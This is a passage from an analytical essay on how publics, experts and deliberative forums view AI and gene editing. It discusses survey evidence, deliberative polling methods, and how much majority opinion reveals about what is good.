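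Countries also differed in how readily people chose the middle answer. More than half of Germans didn't lean either way. Among those who did, 63% were mainly concerned, compared with 83% of Americans who leaned one way. In all of the 25 countries except South Korea and Israel, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

In poorer countries, many of these answers came from people who had never heard of the technology. In Kenya, 49% of people had heard nothing at all about AI, but only 10% declined to say how its growing use made them feel. So at least 39% said how they felt about a technology they knew only from the interviewer's description, which was that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do. In India, 26% gave no answer.

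### Income, jobs, trust and translation

Income looks like a good explanation for the regional differences in Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users, but those differences are small. Claude rated how positive each person was about AI. The share not rated positive was 24% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 26% in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with 35% in North America and 36% in Western Europe. People in poorer regions were also more likely to voice no concerns at all. When regions are weighted by their numbers of interviews, they account for only about half of 1% of the variation in sentiment.

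The regional pattern in the interviews doesn't hold in Pew Research Center's national samples. Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, though Latin America was one of the most positive regions in the interviews. South Koreans were the least worried, though East Asian interviewees were no more positive than North Americans. Awareness of AI rises strongly with national income, but the correlation between awareness and concern across the 25 countries is 0.36, which could be due to chance.

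The most likely reason for the mismatch is who uses Claude. In countries where few people have tried such products, the users are probably enthusiasts, as Anthropic acknowledges, while users in richer countries are more varied. The apparent enthusiasm for AI among poorer people may therefore mostly reflect how unusual its users are in poorer countries.

Income seems to matter more for what people hope AI will do. Learning was the main wish of 14% of interviewees in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide, and people there mentioned teacher shortages and the cost of private education. Starting a business was a more common wish in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. An entrepreneur in Uganda said funding was hard to get there. People in North America and Oceania were more likely to want help managing their lives. East Asia had the largest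 share who wanted financial independence, at 15%, and some of them linked it to supporting their parents, so hopes don't divide simply between rich and poor regions.

Exposure to job loss could also explain the regional differences in sentiment. Concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of sentiment in the interviews, and across the 12 regions the correlation between job concern and less positive sentiment is about 0.7. This is partly circular, because Claude took both measures from the same transcript, and an interviewee who talks about layoffs will usually sound less positive about AI. Anthropic also found worry about displacement spread fairly evenly across job categories, whereas people in threatened occupations should worry more if exposure were the cause. Economic gains from AI did differ by occupation, with 47% of independent workers reporting real benefits compared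 with 14% of employees in institutions.

The evidence for trust as an explanation is somewhat stronger. In countries where more people trust their own government to regulate AI, fewer people are mainly concerned about it, with a correlation of −0.5. Without Greece and India, the correlation weakens to about −0.35, which is no longer distinguishable from chance. Pew Research Center also found that individuals who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust may make people less worried, or people who feel good about AI may assume that someone is managing it well.

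Countries disagree more about whom to trust than about how worried to be. Differences between countries account for about 8% of the variation in trust in one's own country to regulate AI, and 14% of the variation in trust in China to do so. Only 7% of Japanese people trust China to regulate AI, compared with 79% of Nigerians. Pew Research Center reports that people who view the European Union, the United States or China more favourably are also more likely to trust it as a regulator, so these answers probably have little to do with AI policy.

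Translation could create or hide differences, since a word for "excited" may sound more childish or more anxious in one language than in another. Comparing countries that share a language is a rough check. In Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, 39% to 50% of people were mainly concerned, so an 11-point gap can arise without translation. Spain, Argentina and Mexico were within four points of one another despite their different incomes, perhaps because people there heard similar words or because the countries have other things in common. A cleaner test would randomly assign bilingual people to answer in one of their languages.

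The survey method may also have affected the answers. Australians and most Americans answered online, while people elsewhere spoke to an interviewer and may have wanted to sound balanced. But the method can't be the main explanation, because interviewers telephoned both Italians, who were as worried as Americans, and South Koreans, who were the least worried.

### Gene editing in twenty places

In most places, people's approval of gene editing depends on its purpose. *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews with representative samples of adults in 20 places, conducted by telephone or face to face between October 2019 and March 2020.

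| Use of gene editing | Appropriate (median) | Misuse of technology (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a serious disease a baby would have at birth | 70% | 24% |
| Reducing a baby's risk of serious disease later in life | 60% | 33% |
| Research on changing people's genetic characteristics | 30% | 63% |
| Making a baby more intelligent | 14% | 82% |

The medians for treating disease and raising intelligence are 56 points apart. On research, the highest country (India, 56%) and the lowest (France, 16%) are 40 points apart. Opinion therefore depends heavily on both purpose and place, and the medians can hide countries that depart from the usual pattern. A majority in every place, including France, accepted editing to treat a disease present at birth.

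The low approval of research is odd, since treating a baby by gene editing requires research. The question mentioned changing "people's genetic characteristics" without giving a reason, so respondents may have assumed one. In follow-up interviews in Malaysia and Singapore, some people who welcomed cures feared that parents would use the technology to have babies with blond hair and blue eyes.

Younger adults were more likely than older adults to approve of the research in nearly all 20 places. The gap was widest in Sweden, where 38% of younger adults and 19% of older adults approved. Men were more likely than women to approve in 12 places, but this difference faded when people considered treating or preventing disease in babies.

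### Religion and "meddling with nature"

In the United States, views on enhancement differ more by religious commitment than concern about AI differs between countries. Funk and colleagues measured commitment in 2016 with a three-item index. In a similar 2018 survey, Pew counted people as highly religious if they attended services at least weekly, prayed daily and called religion very important in their lives, according to Christianity Today.

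The 2016 survey asked whether each enhancement would be meddling with nature and crossing a line, or just another step in people's long effort to better themselves. Scientific American's *Americans Are Wary about Body Enhancement Technologies* reports that 64% of people with high religious commitment considered editing a baby's genes meddling with nature, while 65% said the same of brain chips and 60% of synthetic blood. Most people with low religious commitment saw all three as part of the long effort at self-improvement.

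Those three percentages are very close, even though only gene editing involves embryos. Many churches have strong teachings about the moral status of embryos. If those teachings were the main reason people objected, the objection should have been much more common for gene editing than for a blood substitute that an adult chooses to receive.

Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used* reports that in 2018, 46% of highly religious Americans accepted gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of disease later in life, compared with 73% of those with low religious commitment. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would account for about 8% of the variation in their answers. Acceptance was higher for treating a disease present at birth, at 57% among the highly religious and 72% among all adults. Both the highly religious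 and the public as a whole were about 11 or 12 points less willing to accept prevention than treatment, so highly religious Americans seem to distinguish between the two about as much as the public does, though fewer of them accept either.

### Belief or general conservatism?

In the international survey by Funk and colleagues, people of the same religion viewed gene-editing research differently in different countries. In India, 57% of Hindus and 59% of Muslims said the research was appropriate. In Malaysia, Muslims tended to disapprove, and in Singapore about half or more of both Muslims and Hindus called it a misuse of technology. Indian Muslims were closer to Indian Hindus than to Malaysian Muslims, which suggests that national circumstances matter more than doctrine on this question.

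Buddhists were split over the research. In Malaysia, 44% found it appropriate and 47% called it a misuse, and Buddhists in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were also divided. Taiwan's Taoists were divided too, with 48% finding it appropriate and 45% calling it a misuse. Singapore's Buddhists gave much the same answers as people there with no religion.

The clearest religious divide is between Christians and people with no religion in Western countries. In the United States, 47% of the unaffiliated approved of the research, compared with 21% of Christians. The difference between the groups again accounts for about 8% of the variation in answers. Surveys in Britain, Canada, Australia and several countries in continental Europe found similar gaps. How important religion is to people also matters. In Australia, 75% of religious people who considered their faith unimportant accepted editing to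 treat disease at birth, compared with 57% of those who considered it very important.

Strong religious belief may lead people to object to a brain chip, perhaps because they think God designed the body. But committed Christians may also be more traditional in general, and would distrust the chip even without their faith. They may be older, too, and older people approve less almost everywhere. The published percentages don't adjust for age or politics.

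Two results suggest that general conservatism isn't the whole explanation. Scientific American cites Pew's 2013 survey on living to 120 as evidence that wide religious differences over new technology are not inevitable. People who disliked all novelty should have objected to radically longer lives too. Hornsey and colleagues also found no detectable link in either survey between political ideology and how much health, happiness or freedom people wanted for themselves, though they found a clear link with cultural tradition. But wanting less happiness is very different from rejecting synthetic blood, and their analysis didn't use the first survey's questions on religiosity.

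A stronger test would ask religious and non-religious people of the same age and party about both enhancement and a new technology with no obvious religious meaning, such as driverless cars. If religious commitment predicted answers only on enhancement, belief would be the better explanation.

### AI experts and the American public

The largest gaps are between people who work on AI and everyone else. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults from Pew's probability panel in August 2024, and 1,013 experts between August and October. The experts were drawn from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered ethics, policy, business and social science as well as technical research.

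Nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the researchers could not weight the expert answers. Those answers represent only the experts who replied. The last column of the table treats the two groups as equal in size, but experts are a tiny part of the population, so they contribute almost nothing to the disagreement among Americans as a whole.

| Opinion | Experts | Public | Share of variation between them |
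|---|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% | 33% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% | 27% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 25% |
| AI will have a positive impact on medical care | 84% | 44% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States | 56% | 17% | 16% |
| I am extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | 10% |
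| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | 6% |
| AI will have a positive impact on elections | 11% | 9% | under 1% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% | under 1% |

The forecasts cover the next 20 years. Differences between the groups account for a third of all the variation on productivity, about eight times the share that differences between countries account for on concern about AI. The experts also had concerns about AI, with 61% expecting it to have a negative effect on elections and 70% highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it.

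Part of the gap may come from experience. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and users among the public found chatbots less helpful than the experts did. The two groups may also have meant different things by AI. Most experts (79%) thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public thought they did so themselves. Zhang and Dafoe found that many people don't count recommendation systems as AI.

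Financial interests and self-selection probably affect experts' views too. People who expect AI to do good are more likely to make a career of it, and people who work in AI are well placed to profit from it. Some 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. The two groups had similar confidence in the government.

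Men and women differed more among the experts than among the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. Sex accounts for about 7% of the variation in the experts' answers and about 2% in the public's. A survey that drew its experts from conferences with a different mix of men and women could therefore find a noticeably larger or smaller gap between experts and the public. These answers also predate the more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 and the incidents that came with them.

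### Disagreement about facts and about ends

Two people can disagree about AI because they expect different results, or because they would judge the same result differently. More evidence might settle the first kind of disagreement, which is about facts, but it might do nothing to settle the second, which is about goals.

Much of the gap between experts and the public is about facts. For example, they disagree about whether AI will lead to fewer jobs, a forecast that can be checked by 2044. The two groups agreed closely on some occupations. In both, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about six in ten expected fewer for journalists. Experts were more likely than the public to expect losses for truck drivers (62% to 33%), a reversal of the usual pattern. Experts seem to think AI will eliminate many particular jobs without necessarily reducing the total, perhaps because they expect new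 jobs to replace those lost.

Worry about job losses depends on whether people expect losses and how bad they think those losses would be. About 56% of the public were highly concerned, compared with 25% of experts, a gap of 31 points. If only people who expected fewer jobs were highly concerned, then about 88% of the people who expected this among the public were highly concerned, but only 64% among the experts. If the rate had been 88% among the experts too, 34% of all experts would have been highly concerned. On that assumption, different forecasts explain about 22 points of the gap. The other nine could reflect differences in what people want, such as how much they value work, or experts' expectation that their own jobs will survive.

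Answers to a question about whether AI's impact will be "positive" don't show whether people disagree about what will happen or about what they want. An expert may answer yes because they expect cures for disease, while a member of the public answers no because they expect unemployment, even though both want cures and neither wants unemployment. Or both may expect machines to do most of the work, which the expert would welcome and the member of the public would hate.

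Policy questions come closer to showing what people want. About six in ten of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. More of the experts were unsure, but among people who took a side, about seven in ten in both groups worried more about too little regulation, so the agreement looks genuine.

Experts and the public agree less about personal control than the 57% and 55% in the table suggest, because 26% of the public were unsure, compared with 4% of experts. Of those who gave a view, 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control. Experts were also far more willing to give up some control in future. About half expected to trust AI one day to make important decisions for them, compared with 13% of the public. This gap could reflect another difference in forecasts of how reliable AI will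 become, but some people may refuse to hand over such decisions however reliable it is.

Agreement on regulation in general does not extend to every restriction. Dreksler and colleagues found that AI researchers were much more opposed than the public to a ban on AI systems with experiences of their own. They recruited researchers who had published at leading technical conferences, a narrower group than Pew's experts, so both the subject and the choice of experts could explain the difference.

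To find out whether experts and the public want different things, a survey would have to ask both groups about the same future. Researchers could describe one future in detail, with AI doing half of today's work and everyone's income secure, and ask how good it would be. If the two groups gave similar ratings, their disagreement would be mainly about whether that future is likely. Pew did not ask such a question, so its survey shows a wide disagreement about facts but cannot show how far the two groups want different things.

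### Where parties agree and where they split

Republicans and Democrats are closest on questions about AI companies. In August 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats (including people who lean towards each party) told McClain and colleagues that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. They were also fairly close on regulation, with 55% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats worried that the government would do too little. That nine-point gap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers.

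Republicans and Democrats split when the question is about the government itself. In the same survey, taken when Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump took office, Pew Research Center asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. The wording had changed, but the parties more likely switched places because people were judging the president.

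If so, the split is weak evidence of what either party wants from AI, and the parties could swap places again after the next change of president. People elsewhere seem to answer similarly. In many of the 25 countries, people's trust in their own country's regulation was related to their party affiliation or support for the governing coalition. Europeans who supported right-wing populist parties were less likely than others to trust the European Union to regulate AI, and more likely to trust the United States.

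Even the split over the government is modest by the measure used for countries and experts, with about 3% of the variation lying between the parties in both years. HuffPost and YouGov produced a much larger split by telling people that President Obama wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, which does not exist. About 20% of the variation in opposition then lay between the parties.

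## What changes when people learn and deliberate

Most of the people whose answers produced these gaps responded within seconds, often on subjects they knew little about. A deliberative poll aims to find out what a whole population would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026). The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and the Deliberative Democracy Lab he directs at Stanford University has run more than 150 of these polls. Several recent ones are about AI.

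### Six steps

In October 2023 the Stanford lab and Meta, the company that owns Facebook, held a weekend forum on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part online. Each step in a deliberative poll is meant to correct a weakness of ordinary polls or public meetings:

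1. Organisers invite a random sample, so that the keenest people don't dominate. For this forum, YouGov recruited from its opt-in panels instead, then randomly assigned interested people to the event or to a control group.
2. Participants answer a survey before they see any material, which records their starting opinions.
3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, so that nobody has to answer from ignorance or from one side's case. An advisory committee checked this one.
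4. They join small groups at random, which brings together people who might never otherwise talk. Software ran the discussions, prompting quiet members and stepping in when someone was rude.
5. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. This lets participants raise points that the briefing left out.
6. They answer the first survey again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

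### What a control group can show

People in the control group answer both surveys but receive no briefing and join no discussion. If their answers change too, the cause must be something other than the event, such as the news or answering the same questions twice.

Answering twice in itself changes people's answers. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed the 2023 forum and a 2022 forum on safety in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). In 2022 the control group's answers became less spread out on nearly every question, although nobody had given its members any information. Without a control group, the organisers might have credited discussion with bringing people together.

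Control groups are common in Stanford's recent work but not universal. The lab's forums with Meta in 2022, 2023 and 2024 all had one. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, compared 254 participants with 340 controls. *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 event at 38 American colleges and universities, had no control group.

Even with random assignment, the comparison is imperfect. In 2023 only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. The organisers did not send that survey to invitees who stayed away, so they were comparing people willing to spend a weekend at the forum with controls who only had to be willing to complete a survey.

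A control group also can't show which part of the event changed people's minds, but an extra survey halfway through can help. South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors included one. According to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 57.0% of those who took a side at the start wanted to resume construction. The share was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session of discussion. The discussion hardly changed the overall balance, though many individuals may have made up their minds or switched sides. In the paper's simulations of the panel, language models reproduced neither the real participants' starting opinions nor the later changes.

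### More positive about AI, and more aware of its faults

After the 2023 forum, more participants in all four countries thought AI had a positive impact.

| Country | AI has a positive impact, before | After | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
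| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

These changes are for participants only and don't subtract any change among the controls. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, so some may have become more positive about AI because they enjoyed using it rather than because an argument persuaded them.

People became more critical of chatbots in some respects and less critical in others. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. The share of people who thought chatbots would make students lose the ability to think critically fell in every country, but by only 0.7 points in the United States, compared with 7.1 in Brazil.

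Opinion can also move in different directions at different events. At the 2023 event, the share who thought people would feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose in all four countries, including from 31.3% to 38.9% in Germany. A year later, around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in a forum on AI agents. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that a similar statement about loneliness lost support there. The countries, the product and the briefing had all changed, so any of them could be the reason.

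In November 2025, another 503 people in the United States and India discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as a requirement that users approve an action before the agent completes it. A poll with only a question about whether people wanted AI to handle their money would not have shown that safeguards affected their views.

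The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a quicker format, ask people around the world about AI every other month. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, who answered through an AI-assisted website designed to bring out their reasons as well as their opinions. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the round on AI agents, nearly half of participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders mainly responsible. These figures describe participants' views during the round and don't measure whether taking part changed them.

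### Does discussion reduce disagreement?

Goyal and colleagues' two forums provide an unusually good test because both had large control groups. The table uses variance, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The last row, calculated from the rank correlations they report, estimates how often the person in a pair who was keener on a proposal in the first survey was less keen than the other in the second.

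| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| "No opinion" answers, before | 7.3% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| "No opinion" answers, after | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Typical change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
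| Pairs of people who swapped places | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |

Discussion clearly helped people form opinions, since "no opinion" answers fell much further among participants than among controls. Its effect on disagreement depended on the subject. Participants moved further apart on 28 questions about the metaverse, which almost never happened in the control group. On chatbots, they came somewhat closer together than the controls did. Goyal and colleagues counted only people who gave a rating both before and after the event, so the growing disagreement about the metaverse in 2022 didn't come from people who formed their first opinion there.

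The last row gives only modest support to the claim that discussion makes people reconsider their positions. Pairs of participants swapped places more often than pairs of controls on over 90% of the questions, but the difference is about three percentage points. Among the controls, who just answered twice, nearly a third or more of pairs swapped places, which suggests that many of their answers were unstable to begin with.

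The average views of parties may converge even where individuals' views don't. Hewitt and colleagues examined four American deliberative polls on subjects such as voting, climate policy and chatbots. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank by 0.31 points. The standard deviation of all answers fell by about 0.13. If the standard deviation started at around 3, a 6% drop in variance, like those in Goyal and colleagues' control groups, would account for about 0.09 of that fall. Repeated questioning is less able to explain the narrower party gap, because random errors tend to cancel out in a party's average.

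Hewitt and colleagues also had 4,088 Americans chat with an AI model, most of them about the same proposals and the rest about travel. Those who discussed the proposals tended to change their views in the same direction as people in the deliberative polls, but the party gap did not shrink. Perhaps the gap narrows only when people meet their opponents, or perhaps the chats were too short, since they lasted ten minutes on average, far less than a deliberative poll.

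These mixed results fit the wider research. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation, about half of which reported that polarisation increased and half that it decreased. In Kahan and colleagues' nanotechnology experiment, reading a balanced text was enough to make the views of people with different values diverge. Learning about a technology can therefore reveal a disagreement that people hadn't noticed when they knew little about it.

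### Who sets the agenda, and who turns up

Critics object that whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. Stanford replies that outsiders check the material, and that participants read both sides and question experts who disagree with each other. Reviewers for the November 2025 forum included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

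These safeguards offer less protection against a poorly chosen subject. That forum's partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, and its guiding questions, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who would rather live without AI agents could say so in the discussion, but the guiding questions were not about that choice. Organisers could test their own influence by having a company and a campaign group each brief a random half of the participants.

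Another worry is that people talk each other into more extreme views. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that this happens when like-minded people deliberate. Random assignment to groups is meant to prevent it, but groups still differ by chance. At *Shaping Our Future*, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate how far 6,232 statements supported or opposed the proposal under discussion, on a scale from 0 to 2. In groups where average support was half a point higher, opinion moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants who had said nothing about a proposal also moved, by about 0.6 points.

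That pattern doesn't prove that the talk caused the change, since people may have spoken in favour because the briefing had already won them over. If the talk did cause it, what a person concludes depends partly on who else was in the group. This matters little when organisers average the answers of a hundred groups, but much more for a citizens' jury, in which one small group hears evidence and makes recommendations. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered whether AI should distribute electricity during partial power shortages. A jury with different members might have reached a different conclusion.

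The people who accept an invitation are also unusual. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for the 2023 forum, of whom a third were interested and fewer than one in ten took part. Before the forum, about 60% of the American participants had used a chatbot, while Pew found the following year that only a third of the public had. Chang and colleagues say their weighted results apply to each country's whole population, but weighting can't fully correct for an interest in AI. Their comparison of participants' attitudes with the control group's can't show whether the results apply that widely either, because everyone in the control group had also said they were interested in taking part.

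The bias may not affect every result. Chang and colleagues found that chatbot users and non-users generally held similar views and changed them in the same direction, though non-users were more cautious about some proposals, such as letting chatbots be offensive. But non-users who volunteer for a weekend of discussion about AI may be very different from those who would never consider it.

Finally, the effects of deliberation may fade. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin et al., 2024) followed up a 2019 poll of more than 500 American voters. About a year later, participants still voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. This shows that a few days of discussion can have lasting effects, but not that people keep their new opinions on particular policies. A politician who wants to know what voters will accept next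 year needs opinions that last, but an informed judgement can still be useful if people later forget it.

### Asking about values

In most deliberative polls, people judge specific proposals. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents a way to ask people what matters to them when they make such judgements, and calls the result a moral graph.

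Participants start with a difficult situation, such as someone asking an AI model for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviews them about how the AI should respond and what it should pay attention to, then summarises their answer on a "values card". One person's card might be about helping the user think through her own beliefs, and another's about directing her to people she trusts.

A language model next looks for pairs of cards in which one value could be a wiser version of the other. The researchers call a value wiser if it clarifies what was really important in the earlier value or balances it with other important values. The model writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If a majority agree, the researchers draw an arrow to the wiser value's card for that situation. Following the arrows leads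 to the values that participants considered wisest.

The arrows can show agreement between two people who began with different values, if both come to see a third value as an improvement, whereas counting cards would only show which values were popular. Of the participants, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants.

The stories are the weak point, because the researchers instructed the model to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants heard only the case for it. Some might have agreed just as readily with a story about someone moving the other way. Showing a random half of the participants the original story and the other half its reverse would reveal how many arrows depend on the storytelling.

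### Speaking for people who are not yet born

None of these methods includes future generations, who will live longest with the results. In Japan, researchers have tried to represent them through "future design", in which some participants speak on their behalf.

In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the idea with a game played by groups of three. Each group could take a larger sum of money, which would leave less for the groups after it, or a smaller sum that would not. When nobody spoke for the later groups, 28% of groups chose the smaller sum. When the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, 60% did.

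The experiment shows that people will give up some money when someone in the room makes the case for those who are absent, which happens in few ordinary negotiations. It doesn't show that the players had come to care more about later groups, because the researchers had given one of the three a reason to argue for the smaller sum, and that person needed to persuade only one other to have a majority.

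The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, has used the method for real planning. It asked some residents to imagine living there in 2060, while others spoke as themselves. Those speaking as themselves tended to focus on present problems, while those speaking from 2060 were more willing to take on long and difficult projects. The 2060 group's proposals still rested on guesses about what people then would want. Residents can guess fairly safely that future residents will need clean water, but it is much harder to say whether they will want brain chips or a life without paid work.

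## How much these preferences show about what is good

Even if the residents of Yahaba knew exactly what people will want in 2060, they would still have to decide why those wishes should count. There are three different reasons to heed a preference:

- It may be evidence of what is good, because the person may have judged correctly.
- Satisfying it may be part of the person's welfare.
- The person may have a right to a say, however well or badly they judge.

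People's preferences can be weak evidence of what is good and still determine what may be done to them. For example, a large majority of Americans told Pew that they would not want a brain chip, though most had heard nothing about such chips. Their answers are weak evidence of whether chips would do more good than harm, but a surgeon may not operate on anyone who refuses. Someone who has lived with an implant for years knows much more about it than those respondents do, but has no right to decide for them.

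How much people benefit from getting what they want depends on what welfare is. If only feelings matter, they gain nothing unless their lives feel better. Some philosophers think that getting what you want makes your life go well, but even they have trouble with wishes about remote events. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an illness and wanting her to recover. She does recover, long after he has forgotten her, and it is hard to believe that his life went better as a result. Someone who hopes that humanity will reach other stars likewise seems to gain little if it happens 10,000 years after they die. Welfare is a much better reason to heed what people say about their own work and health than to heed their hopes for the distant future.

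### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the conditions. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. They all have the same chance, above one half, of being right, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

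If each person has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 people will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 2,001 will be wrong only about four times in a million. But if each person has a 45% chance, the majority of 2,001 is almost certain to be wrong.

Averaging people's estimates can also cancel out their errors. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the estimate of a randomly chosen member. They found that crowds almost always meet this definition, even when their members are biased. In sports-betting data they reanalysed, the crowd's predictions were not particularly accurate but were still more accurate than those of individuals. This is a good reason to consult many people rather than one, but the crowd may still be wrong.

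John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that if all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures prefer one of them, that one is better. Few survey respondents meet this standard, since nobody has lived to 150 or shared a society with digital minds. Retired people come closest, because they have lived with and without a job. Their views on a world without paid work deserve extra weight, although they stopped working while most younger people still had jobs.

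These arguments all assume that there is a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, values that a society constructed before the vote could supply that answer. The assumption therefore doesn't require moral facts that are independent of all human opinion.

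For survey answers to be evidence of what is good, people must also be answering the right question. Someone who tells a pollster that they don't want treatment to slow their own ageing hasn't judged whether such treatments would be good for society.

### Two thousand people who make the same mistake

Respondents who never meet can still make the same mistakes. They may have seen the same films and read the same news, and they have all just heard the same description from the pollster. Secret voting keeps people from copying one another, but it doesn't remove these shared causes of error.

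Suppose the errors of *n* judges all have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. Their average error then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average error of *m* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The table applies the formula to a typical national poll and to the 80,508 people whom Claude interviewed for Anthropic.

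| Correlation between errors | 2,000 people are worth | 80,508 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 80,508 |
| 0.001 | 667 | 988 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

However large the sample, it counts for no more than 1/ρ independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise concluded that the upper limits on what such sources can contribute "tend to be remarkably low". This limit applies only when the sample is treated as a panel of judges, and it doesn't make 2,000 randomly chosen people a less accurate measure of what the public thinks.

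A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, though nobody has measured it for questions like these. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models on judging how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about two independent judges. Kohli's rough estimates for people, on that task and two similar ones, imply that ten readers are worth between four and six independent readers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. Those tasks had a rough answer key, the majority view of 100 readers, but nobody can calculate the correlation for judgments about the distant future because they have no key.

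Shared errors also limit Condorcet's result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised theorem in which even an enormous majority is no more reliable than the circumstances its members share. If those circumstances lead most people to the wrong answer 30% of the time and to the right answer otherwise, an electorate of any size will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

A pollster who wants better evidence of what is good should therefore look for people whose mistakes are likely to differ. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one most different from the rest. Majorities in all 20 places accepted gene editing to treat disease at birth, and by this reasoning that is better evidence than a majority in one country from a sample 20 times larger. Deliberation can make the evidence better or worse, because participants learn from one another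 but also absorb any mistake in the briefing.

### How far a poll should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone considers a new technology equally likely to be good or bad for society. They think a majority would oppose it with probability 0.9 if it were bad. If it were good, they put the probability at 0.6, because people often object to new things that turn out well. They then learn that a majority is opposed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the technology is bad becomes

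(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

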